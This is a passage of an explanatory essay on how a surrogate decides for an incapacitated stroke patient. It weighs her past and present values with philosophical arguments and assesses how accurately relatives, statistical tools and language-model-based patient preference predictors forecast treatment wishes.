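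Ruth's first stroke damaged her brain, which also raises doubts about where her latest values came from. The stroke may have changed her mind by teaching her what dependence was like, or by making her less able to care about it. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* discusses the related problem of whether changes in a person after electrical brain stimulation are authentic. If we can test a change only against the person's current values, we are relying on the values we are unsure about. The paper proposes considering her values over time. Ruth's sister could ask whether something Ruth had always cared about, such as her family, explains why she stopped dreading help. If so, the change looks like her own, though it looks more like damage from the stroke if she also became indifferent to her grandchildren, her friends and her appearance.

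### Binding a later self

Some people don't want their later selves to overrule them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard her husband as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask her to consent. Parfit thinks the nobleman's wife may feel that nobody can release her from her promise, because the young man she made it to is, in a sense, gone.

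Our sympathy for the young nobleman may come from liking his ideals. If a greedy young man made his wife promise never to let him give any land away, and he grew generous at 50, far fewer people would want her to keep the promise. If our sympathies depend on which values the younger man holds, the case doesn't show that earlier selves have authority over later ones.

Parfit's idea of earlier and later selves can also be a reason to give past values less weight. He thought that psychological connection, such as memory and lasting intentions, is what matters in caring about one's own future, and that it comes in degrees. Franklin-Hall notes that someone who thinks former values matter can still discount them as the connection to the past self weakens. Ruth at 71 is probably less connected to herself at 45 than to herself at 66. Jeff McMahan, whose approach to identity also draws on Parfit,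 reaches a different conclusion about dementia. Byers explains that McMahan considers the interests of a patient in the late stages slight because her mental life has so little unity or reach over time, so the interests she had before the disease carry much more weight.

Some people with bipolar disorder write a real counterpart to the nobleman's document, called a self-binding directive, which asks doctors to treat them during a future episode of mania even if they refuse at the time. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* justifies these directives by treating manic urges as the result of a disorder external to the person's true self. On this view, the true self needs some consistency over time, which mania interrupts. The paper compares its model to one by Davis, in which a patient's wishes when she is not manic should govern because they are dominant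 over time.

None of this means that Ruth's remark should override her letter. She told her sister that she would "never" want to live dependent on others, but she didn't ask her sister to ignore a later change of mind. As far as anyone knows, that change lasted, and she had capacity throughout. She held the older value for some 20 years and the newer one for only five, but that alone doesn't make the older one dominant. If years alone decided the matter, a change of mind late in life would hardly ever count.

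### What the patient would have thought afterwards

Ruth's sister might try to avoid choosing between the past selves by looking ahead. If Ruth would be glad to be alive a year from now, that seems a good reason to give her the tube.

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why this is not so simple. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she most cares about. Some experiences do both. Paul asks readers to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they tell you that life as a vampire is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. You can't work out how good it would be for you, because you don't know what it is like. You also can't simply trust your friends' enthusiasm,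 because they are judging vampire life by vampire values.

Becoming severely disabled can be transformative in both ways. Ruth at 45 could not know what it would be like to depend on others for everything. If she later came to like that life, she would be judging it by standards it had helped form. Her approval would show that the life was good by those standards, but not that Ruth at 45 had been wrong to judge by different ones. As with the patient who is expected to wake, Ruth could make this later judgment only if someone had kept her alive.

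Later approval still counts for something. Hawkins thinks a good has to register with the person who receives it, and so could give later approval a lot of weight as a guide to what would benefit Ruth. People who think a person should be able to refuse to become someone else will give it less weight. For example, a family can reasonably wish they had stopped a relative from joining a cult, even if she is now glad she joined.

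Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. Ruth can no longer ask herself that, but at 66 she had been through a smaller change of the same kind and had come to think well of it. This may be the best evidence her sister will get that Ruth would be willing to face another, although the second stroke has taken far more from her than the first.

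### Weighing one self against another

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, thinks the first half of Paul's problem is manageable. Someone who cannot imagine an experience can still use other people's reports to estimate how likely she is to value it. For the second half, the change in values, he proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should take an average across her past, present and future selves. Each self rates an outcome by its own values, and each rating counts in proportion to a weight:

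U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

Here o is an outcome, u₁(o) is the value the first self puts on it, and w₁ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, she multiplies the overall value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and picks the choice with the highest total.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the feeding tube would certainly give Ruth some years awake but dependent, and that without it she would die. These invented ratings run from 0 to 10:

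| Self | Feeding tube | No feeding tube |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 45 | 2 | 7 |
| Ruth at 66 | 7 | 3 |
| Ruth at 73, if she adapts | 8 | 2 |

If Ruth at 45 and Ruth at 66 get equal weight and the future gets none, the tube scores 4.5 (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7) and refusing it scores 5 (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3), so her sister should refuse. If Ruth at 45 gets 0.4 of the weight and Ruth at 66 gets 0.6, the tube scores 5.0 and refusing scores 4.6, so her sister should accept. The choice switches when the weight on Ruth at 45 falls below four-ninths, or about 44 per cent.

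Counting the ratings of a future self can have the same effect. If Ruth at 45 and Ruth at 66 each get a weight of 0.45 and Ruth at 73 gets 0.1, the tube scores higher, 4.85 to 4.7. But Ruth at 73 will not exist if she dies at 71. The 2 in the last row is how a surviving Ruth would rate a death she had escaped, and it is debatable whether that rating should count against letting her die.

The ratings also have to be on a common scale. Suppose that Ruth at 45 felt less strongly than the table implies and rated the tube 3 and refusal 6. She would still have preferred refusal, but with equal weights the tube would score higher, 5 to 4.5. Nobody can measure whether a strong dislike at 45 was as strong as a strong liking at 66.

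Pettigrew designed the method for people making their own decisions, who can choose their weights within fairly wide limits. Ruth never chose any, so her sister would still have to decide how much each period of Ruth's life should count. Following the most recent values, for instance, means giving Ruth at 66 a weight of 1. Her sister can still use the method to check how much a decision depends on the exact weights. If she thinks Ruth at 66 deserves clearly more weight than Ruth at 45, she can accept the tube on these ratings without deciding exactly how much more.

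### How firmly the patient held her values

Daniel Brudney, who holds that surrogates should continue the life the patient actually led, has proposed a way to decide how much a patient's values should count. He starts from the idea that a patient without capacity has no self-determination left to respect. According to *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, he looks instead to authenticity, which he defines as "the capacity to be a particular self". He thinks the surrogate should work out what the patient would want done, rather than what she would choose at one particular moment. With John Lantos, Brudney contrasts authenticity with agency, the ability to choose for reasons. A person can exercise agency in a single choice, but authenticity takes many choices, through which she builds a life around her own beliefs and values.

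In *Substituted Judgment and the Paradigm Case Mistake* (2025), Brudney argues that authenticity comes in degrees, and that the answer to the hypothetical question should carry more weight when authenticity is greater. In *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, an editorial in the same issue of the American Journal of Bioethics, Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) list his four "axes" of authenticity: how consistent the patient's values were over time (diachronic unity), how well they fitted together at any one time (synchronic unity), how far she had reflected on and affirmed them, and how committed she was to them.

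Brudney compares two Jehovah's Witnesses who need blood and cannot decide for themselves. One has long been devout. The other is a recent convert who is not particularly devout and has belonged to several faiths. Both would refuse the transfusion if they could speak, so surrogates who apply substituted judgment in the usual way would withhold blood from both. Brudney thinks the first man's answer nearly settles the matter, while the second man's may carry relatively little weight. The mistake his title refers to is taking the first man as the model for everyone.

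The contrast is persuasive, but the two men differ in more than how long they have held their beliefs. The convert is also half-hearted, and that alone might explain why his answer seems to count for less. A better test of diachronic unity would be a man who converted last year after long thought and has organised his life around his new faith. His values would have little unity over time, but he would have reflected on them and committed to them, and it would be much harder to argue that respect for him required the transfusion.

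It also seems odd that the half-hearted convert's refusal should lose most of its force when he passes out, since a doctor would ordinarily have to accept it while the convert was awake. Brudney can reply that the convert's agency has gone and only his authenticity remains. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, Brudney and Lantos go further and argue that doctors should respect a refusal of life-sustaining treatment only when it is consistent with the patient's authentic values, even if she makes it herself. That removes the oddity, but it would also let doctors overrule a competent patient because her choice was out of character.

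Moore and colleagues report that even commentators who shared Brudney's doubts in their published replies were reluctant to give up the idea that decisions should follow a patient's own values. Some put even more emphasis on finding out what the patient would have wanted. Sulmasy and Snyder, who proposed the substituted interests model, criticised the false accuracy and certainty of such attempts and said that the pressures of clinical practice have distorted substituted judgment. Weiss Goitiandia and Batten observed that clinicians and surrogates struggle to turn a patient's values into a decision even when they know them. In the editors' view, only Lantos fully faced Brudney's point that many of these decisions involve an "irreducible uncertainty", which better communication about values would not remove.

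Moore and colleagues agree with Brudney that the hypothetical question has become a "blunt instrument", and that clinicians sometimes ask it because an answer makes things easier for them or for the family. But they wonder whether struggling with the question together might be morally significant, even if nobody expects an accurate answer. Ruth's sister and children might well find it so, although it would not tell them what to do if they still disagreed.

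Ruth's score on Brudney's axes is mixed. If she reversed her view of dependence in her sixties, her values have little unity over time on the point that matters most. She does well on reflection, because she changed her mind after thinking about it. To judge her commitment, her sister should look at the five years between the letter and the second stroke. If Ruth let her children help her and went on enjoying her days, she was living by what she wrote. If she hid her difficulties and turned carers away, the letter may have concealed how she felt. Even with good evidence, Ruth's predicted answer probably wouldn't settle the matter, and her sister would have to give more weight to comfort, awareness and the pleasure Ruth could still take in company.

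In Ruth's case, most of these rules tend to favour the feeding tube. They would conflict if she had instead been untroubled by the thought of dependence at 45 and then, at 66, after months of needing help, had written that she would rather die than live like that again. Following her latest values would then mean refusing the tube, and so would Dworkin's argument. Dresser's argument would still favour the tube if Ruth were likely to be awake and content. Her sister would have to decide whether to follow the letter and let Ruth die, even though Ruth might have enjoyed the years the tube would have given her.

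## How relatives and AI systems produce a prediction

After Ruth's sister decides which of Ruth's views should count, she still has to predict what Ruth, holding those views, would say about two tubes she never discussed. The sister could rely on her memories of Ruth. A statistical tool could use the answers of people who resemble Ruth, and a language model could use things Ruth wrote. Researchers test all three methods in much the same way. They describe an imaginary illness to people who have capacity, ask what treatment they would want, and count how often the predictions match their answers. This may not be the right test for someone in Ruth's position.

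### What relatives draw on

A relative draws on what the patient has said, including about other people's illnesses, and on how the patient coped with earlier illnesses of her own. Doctors supply a prognosis. The relative then imagines the patient making the decision and usually answers yes or no, seldom estimating how likely that answer is to be right.

In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of such predictions, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 imaginary situations. In one situation, patients imagined that a major stroke had left them in a coma and on a ventilator, and that after a few months their doctor thought recovery unlikely. They said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across the studies, surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Several other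 studies found that doctors did worse.

A more recent review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a similar median accuracy of 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent. In one 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates scored 17 per cent on one scenario and 97 per cent on another, so a relative's accuracy seems to depend heavily on the question.

Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted no better when the patient had chosen them as surrogates or had talked to them about treatment. Two small studies in the dementia review suggest that discussion does help. In Sulmasy's study of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with markedly better predictions. In the other, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) supports Shalowitz and colleagues, and adds that discussion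 seems only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, discussion makes families more confident but no more accurate, although listening to a patient explain her values may help more than hearing which treatments she wants.

Surrogates' accuracy is hard to score when they say they don't know what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which 60 per cent of surrogates were unsure how the patient would feel about continuing life-sustaining treatment, and only 35 per cent of patient-surrogate pairs agreed on the goals of care. The paper also cites a review in which measured accuracy rose when surrogates had to choose an answer.

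Johansson and Broström point out that some studies count "unsure" as "yes". Suppose that of 100 surrogates, 60 predict correctly, 20 predict wrongly and 20 are unsure. A study of them will report 75 per cent accuracy if it leaves out the unsure ones (60 of 80), 60 per cent if it counts them as wrong, and 70 per cent if it counts "unsure" as "yes" and half of the unsure surrogates' patients had said yes. Counting "unsure" as "yes" also discards the useful information a surrogate gives doctors by admitting she doesn't know.

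### Relatives' own wishes

A relative with little evidence of what the patient would want may rely on her own wishes, because they are easier to consult. Psychologists call this projection. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues found that when an imaginary patient's wishes were unclear, people were more likely to choose the treatment they would want themselves.

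In October 2026 Lauren Hersch Nicholas and her colleagues published a larger experiment in *JAMA Network Open*. Nearly 6,000 American adults each considered two unconscious 85-year-olds with a sudden, severe illness, one with dementia and one without. Both patients had depended on others before going into hospital. The participants said whether a surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment, such as a feeding tube. Pieters, in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, gives the percentages who recommended it:

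| What the patient's directive requested | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| No directive | 15.6 | 38.9 |
| Life-sustaining treatment | 41.0 | 66.3 |
| Comfort-focused care | 7.6 | 14.4 |

Participants were much more likely to recommend treatment if the patient had requested it in writing, and much less likely if the patient had dementia. A patient with dementia who had requested treatment in writing was about as likely to get a recommendation for it as a patient without dementia who had written nothing. Participants who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves also recommended it more often, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026).

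The experiment cannot show how accurate the participants were, because there was no real patient whose answer could be compared with theirs. The descriptions also left out the chance of survival and the severity of the dementia, so some participants may reasonably have assumed that the patient with dementia had a worse prognosis. That could explain part of the gap between the two columns, but it does not easily explain why participants who wanted treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for a stranger.

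Some mistakes that look like projection may have a different source. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. It suggests that some wrong predictions come from different attitudes to risk. Ruth's sister might know exactly how much Ruth would enjoy another year with her grandchildren, and still accept a small chance of that year when Ruth would not. Other surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. In one study cited by the life-story paper, 78 per cent of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

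Relatives can score respectably by projecting their own wishes onto the patient. Suppose 80 per cent of people would refuse some treatment, and every relative reports her own wishes. Even if relatives' wishes had no connection with patients', the two would match 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is also the average in the 2006 review. Relatives probably know more than this example assumes, since the scenarios in the review varied and people in the same family often think alike, but they could score 68 per cent while knowing rather little about the patient.

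### A tool that ignores the patient

In that example, a tool that answered "refuse" for everybody would be right more often than the relatives. It would be right about the 80 per cent who would refuse, without using any information about individual patients.

Real surrogates have been less accurate than this kind of rule. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about treatment for an acute stroke. One scenario offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. The others offered the drug or an alternative, such as a procedure to remove the clot or a place in a clinical trial. The table compares the surrogates' accuracy in three of the scenarios with that of a rule that always predicts the patients' more common answer.

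| Choice | Surrogates correct | Majority answer correct | Patients in the minority whom surrogates identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Drug or clot removal | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Drug or standard trial | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. In the first scenario, 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted "yes" equally often. Chance alone would have made them agree about 95.1 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

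κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 96 per cent accuracy here is a poor result. In the fourth scenario, which offered a trial with a different design, kappa was slightly below zero.

Still, the surrogates identified a few of the patients with unusual wishes, while the majority rule misses all of them. These patients most need individual predictions, because anyone who knew nothing about them would predict their wishes incorrectly. But there are so few of them that identifying them raises a tool's overall accuracy only slightly.

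The majority can be very large on a question close to Ruth's. Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, analysed the answers of 1,430 Swiss people aged 58 or over. They had to imagine that an accident, stroke or heart attack had left them without mental capacity and very unlikely to regain it. In that situation, 92.2 per cent would forgo life-prolonging treatment. Among 1,000 such people, a tool that always answered "forgo" would be right about 922 and wrong about the 78 who wanted to be kept alive.

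The survey's wording probably enlarged that majority, because it said the treatment people could forgo "would only serve to prolong your life and suffering", and few people want to prolong their suffering. Ruth's doctors could not assume from this figure that she would refuse a feeding tube, especially if she might spend the extra years awake and enjoying visits.

### Predicting from similar people

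In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues tested a tool only slightly more complex than the majority rule. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she would refuse it otherwise. The rule came from surveys of what most Americans wanted, and used no information about the individual. When a scenario gave no odds, the researchers based the prediction on whether it described the outlook in positive or negative terms.

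The rule, which can be stated in one line, was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, about the same as the 78.4 per cent for surrogates who knew the patient and were given the same scenarios. Shalowitz and colleagues think surrogates scored above their usual 68 per cent because many of these scenarios were easier, involving the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as coma and resuscitation.

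A patient preference predictor (PPP) adds facts about the patient. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed it in 2014. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would survey many people about their age, sex, education, religion, health, general values and relevant experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient like Ruth arrived without a directive, her doctors would enter her characteristics and condition, and the model would estimate the probability that she would want each treatment.

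The Swiss survey illustrates how such a model would work. With other characteristics held constant, women were 11.2 percentage points less likely than men to want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, and people aged 65 to 74 were 10.1 points less likely than those aged 58 to 64. Suppose the model gives a man of 60 a 70 per cent chance of wanting resuscitation. For a woman of 71 who is otherwise like him, the chance would be roughly 49 per cent (70 − 11.2 − 10.1). If the doctors wanted a yes or no, her age and sex alone would change the prediction from yes to no.

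This troubles critics who say that a PPP judges people by their group. Shalowitz and colleagues had given the example of a highly educated Native American man of 70 with severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. They wrote that if 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, this would be strong evidence that he would too. That is statistically correct, but his education and ancestry are probably not the reasons he would give for refusing, and he may be one of the 10 per cent who would accept.

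Shalowitz and colleagues reply that the tool uses only the characteristics that the data connect with treatment preferences, and weights them only as far as the data support, without treating everyone in a group as wanting the same thing. Relatives also generalise, as when a son says that people of his father's generation don't like a fuss. These replies answer the charge of stereotyping fairly well. They don't answer critics who think that respect for a patient requires a decision based on her own reasons, because even a perfectly accurate group prediction isn't based on those reasons.

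Starke and colleagues built the first PPP to use machine learning and described it in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). This is the resuscitation study that Truog and Morrison criticised for ignoring context. Starke and colleagues trained three models on survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences.

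The researchers tested the models with fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been the test group. The best average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models did better than the participants' partners.

How good 70.6 per cent is depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. Vilpert and colleagues put the share at 58.6 per cent in the 2019/2020 wave of the same Swiss survey. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, put it at 65.2 per cent, using a slightly different sample from that wave. Starke and colleagues used another sample, but if their participants answered in similar proportions, always predicting "yes"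 would have been right for between 59 and 65 people in every 100, compared with about 71 for the best model. Knowing something about the person therefore probably added between 5 and 12 correct predictions per 100 people.

That is a modest gain, but answers about resuscitation are hard to predict because people are so divided. On the question about lasting incapacity, 92.2 per cent gave the same answer, so a PPP could score above 90 per cent by predicting that answer for everyone. A score of 70.6 per cent on resuscitation is therefore more impressive than a score above 90 per cent on lasting incapacity would be.

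The model also learns people's mistakes. Meier and colleagues found that only 9.3 per cent of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside hospital, and that people who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. A model that predicts respondents' answers perfectly will predict some choices that a doctor could have changed by explaining the odds.

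### Building a model of one person

Earp and colleagues proposed the P4 in 2024, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, partly to meet the objection about groups. A P4 would base its prediction on Ruth's own emails, social media posts and medical records, rather than on what people like her want. It could also use answers she had given to imaginary scenarios while she had capacity. Patients could choose which sources the system used and how much each counted. The system would give a predicted answer to a question about treatment, perhaps with an explanation in words.

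The proposal uses a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Engineers can adapt such a model to one person in two main ways.

The first is fine-tuning. A program takes a passage that Ruth wrote and has the model predict each next word. Whenever the model gives a low probability to the word Ruth used, the program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that word more likely. After many passages, the model writes more like Ruth. Developers hope it will also answer questions about treatment as she would have, but the training only improves its prediction of her next word. An archive of birthday messages and gardening tips could teach the model Ruth's tone without teaching it her views on feeding tubes, so its answer about them would sound like Ruth but reflect other people's opinions.

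Someone can also prompt the model without changing its internal numbers, by giving it Ruth's letter, a summary of her medical record and the prognosis, then asking what she would choose. Prompting makes it easier to control which period of Ruth's life the prediction reflects. Her sister could include only what Ruth wrote after her first stroke, or date each document and ask the model to give more weight to later ones. A model fine-tuned on everything Ruth ever wrote could give her old views too much influence, as with Stephan's old posts about immobility.

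In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp and colleagues discuss the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's objection that details in a prompt, such as politeness and choice of words, can change a model's output substantially. If "Would she want the tube?" and "Would she refuse the tube?" lead to opposite predictions, at least one of them is wrong. Earp and colleagues suggest remedies including combining the results of several prompts, and they point out that the wording of a question affects people's answers too.

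As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. As evidence that one could work, they cite a study in which a language model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and values. They give its accuracy as about 85 per cent, but the study reported that figure as a ratio, meaning that the model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the model would have matched about 68 per cent (0.85 × 80). The interviews covered people's lives and opinions in general, so the result is only indirect evidence about medical decisions.

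### Tests of personalised systems

ACPAgent, built in Singapore by Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), has the highest score for a medical system of this kind. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* describes the system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as a person's proxy. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 told it their preferences, then considered five scenarios in which their heart might stop, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. Participants agreed with ACPAgent on 86.7 per cent of the decisions, or 65 out of 75.

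If the 75 decisions were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 77 to 93 per cent, but each person made five of them, so the true uncertainty is greater. The study also did not compare the system with a majority rule. Most people probably want resuscitation during a treatable infection, and far fewer want it with weeks to live, so a tool given only the prognosis might have done well too. The participants had only just told the system what they wanted, whereas a relative may have to rely on a conversation from years ago.

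The National University of Singapore is developing a P4 that learns a person's priorities from structured scenarios. NUS Medicine's web page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement for "an early prototype" and lists the ACPAgent paper among its references. The figure appears to be the same result as in that paper, so it should not count as a second success.

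In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on many more decisions, but with synthetic patients. They used a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between two options. Here the options were treatments that differed in cost, expected survival, the chance of long-term survival and limits on the patient's health. The researchers used the answers of real people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients, each with answers to 48 questions. They gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions and had it predict the other 20.

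GPT-4's predictions were right 70.5 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 68.3 to 72.7). When the researchers chose the 28 examples at random, it scored 69.9 per cent. In a separate experiment that varied the number of examples, accuracy was 53 per cent with five, barely better than chance, and 64 per cent with ten. Further examples added little. Predictions were more accurate when the two treatments differed more noticeably.

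GPT-4 may have achieved these results by learning what patients wanted on average rather than what each of them wanted. If all 50 patients cared most about survival, for example, it could have done well by learning only that. The same group's later abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describes earlier work with accuracy of about 70 per cent as predicting "average patient choices" from homogeneous data, meaning that the patients had similar preferences. It remained unclear whether language models could predict how one patient's choices differ from another's.

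### The pull towards the common answer

Language models seem to give the majority's answer even more often than people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices with those of several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each had to decide which of two patients should get a kidney, given the patients' ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependents. Across 14 such choices, people chose the less popular patient 17.3 per cent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 per cent. The models also rarely chose an option such as tossing a coin, even when the researchers allowed it.

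This tendency can raise a predictor's score and still be harmful. When 83 per cent of people agree, a model that always gives the majority's answer will be right 83 per cent of the time. But it will present that answer as a prediction about Ruth, and her sister can't tell from the answer alone whether anything about Ruth affected it.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on a small set of human decisions. Afterward, the models' choices were closer to those people make in general, and the models expressed indecision more often, though they still did not match the pattern of human uncertainty. Predicting what people in general would choose is also different from predicting what one person would choose.

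A much simpler model, fitted to one person's own choices, might do better at predicting that person in a test like this. It could give each feature, such as being younger or drinking less, a weight and predict that the person will choose the patient with the higher total. It might not need many choices to estimate a few weights. A language model that reads the same choices has to find the pattern while also being influenced by what it has learned about how people usually choose. The simpler method would be much harder to use for Ruth's decision, because nobody has a short list of features that would settle it for her, and she never made practice choices from which to estimate the weights.

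Unlike a simple fitted model, a language model can read a letter, but giving it more text about a person may not be enough to make it predict that person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), which analyses four datasets, argues that richer personas, the descriptions of a person in a prompt, fail to make language models faithful to individuals. The "item mean" in the title is the average answer to each question. Much of such a system's accuracy could come from predicting how people usually answer, with the persona adding little.

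GPT-4, GPT-4o and most of the other models in these tests are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, and newer models may learn more from the same evidence. To find out, a study would have to compare each new model's accuracy with that of always predicting the majority answer, and report how many of the people with unusual wishes the model identifies. It should also deliberately give the model another patient's documents. If the predictions for Ruth hardly changed when the model read a stranger's letters instead of hers, that would show that the model was not using her letters.

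The tests also used different material from the original proposal. ACPAgent's users stated their preferences for the system to use, GPT-4 received answers to treatment questions, and Starke and colleagues used a survey about the end of life. None of these systems had to infer a medical choice from the emails and posts a person left behind, which would be the only material in Ruth's case. Her remark at 45 was spoken, so the system would have it only if her sister typed it in, and it would have the letter only if the friend had kept it.

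## Whether a predicted answer can be checked

Researchers got all of these accuracy scores by comparing predictions with the answers of people who had capacity. Ruth's sister can't do that. Suppose someone gives a P4 Ruth's letter and emails, and it predicts that she would refuse the feeding tube. To score that prediction, her sister would need the ground truth, the correct answer against which a prediction is scored, and only Ruth could supply it. There is an argument that nobody could ever obtain it, at least when the prediction concerns a patient's ultimate goals:

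1. What people value varies over time.
2. A claim about what someone values is therefore a claim about that person at a particular time.
3. A patient without capacity cannot tell anyone what she would say if she had capacity.
4. A patient who recovers can answer, but she may have changed in the meantime.
5. So nobody can verify a prediction about the ultimate goals of a patient who lacked capacity at the time.

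### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that people's treatment preferences change, but little evidence that their ultimate goals do, which hardly anyone has measured twice in the same people. The argument works even if ultimate goals rarely change, so long as nobody knows how rarely. If a large study found that 99 people in 100 had the same ultimate goals before and after a serious illness, a recovered patient's account of her goals would be excellent evidence of what they had been, but nobody appears to have done such a study.

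The claim that Ruth values independence has to specify a time, much like the claim that she smokes. This applies even to a goal held for 40 years, which someone might say belongs to a whole life. Forty years is still a period, and one answer at the end of it could neither confirm nor refute a claim about all 40 years.

Giving the claim a date also makes some predictions easier to check. A developer could withhold the letter Ruth wrote at 66, have the system predict from her other papers what she thought of her life that year, and compare the prediction with the letter. Repeating this with a few dozen letters would give the developer an accuracy score for Ruth herself. The score would be useful, but it would measure accuracy only on views she wrote down, and her doctors need to know about a decision she never wrote about.

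Almost by definition, Ruth can't tell us now what she would choose if she had capacity. If she could answer that reliably, she would probably have capacity, and nobody would need a prediction. If she pushed the feeding tube away, that would be evidence of what she wants, and Earp and colleagues advise clinicians to look for such evidence in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, but what she wants is a different question from what she would choose with capacity.

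But many patients lose capacity only temporarily. Doctors can sometimes start a treatment and ask the patient about it later, so it matters a good deal what her answer shows.

### Asking patients who recover

Earp and colleagues want to build a P4, but they concede that the validity of any such method will be "hard, if not impossible, to demonstrate to the satisfaction of all". They give four obstacles. There may be no record of what the patient wanted before she lost capacity. Nobody can confirm the answer with her now. If she dies without treatment, or never regains capacity, nobody can confirm it later. And if she does regain capacity, what she says then may differ from what she would have said before. They add that in some cases a transformative experience may leave doubt about whether she is the same person.

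Better records would remove one of these obstacles for some patients. The difficulty with recovered patients is harder to remove, and it already affects one project. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, an AI researcher working with a Seattle trauma hospital, plans to test models that predict patients' choices from their injuries, medical history, earlier treatment decisions and demographics. He told Belanger in 2025 that he could verify a prediction only if the patient survived and later confirmed it. He hoped for about two-thirds accuracy and had not yet enrolled any patients.

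Emily Moin, the intensive care physician, objected that asking people after they recover does not accurately show what they would have said before. Some patients say that life-saving treatment changed their preferences, because they now know what to expect.

A recovered patient may also answer a different question from the one the predictor tried to answer. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish what a patient would have chosen at the time from whether she is later glad of the decision. They discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl whose treatment for leukaemia had damaged her heart. At about 12 she refused a heart transplant, and several people who talked to her thought she was mature enough to decide. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad.

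Hannah was awake at 12 and refused the transplant. If she had been unconscious and a system had predicted that she would accept it, she would probably have seemed to confirm the prediction at 18.

Treatment can also lead patients to approve of it, which makes a prediction that they would accept it seem correct. Wilkinson and colleagues call preferences self-reinforcing when making a choice makes a person more likely to favour it afterwards. Suppose half of a group of patients would have refused a feeding tube, but everyone who receives one and recovers comes to approve of it. A system that predicted "accept" for every patient would score 100 per cent when researchers asked the survivors, although it had been right about only half of the group. Preferences can also be self-negating, when people regret whichever hard choice they made. An accurate system would then look less accurate than it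 was.

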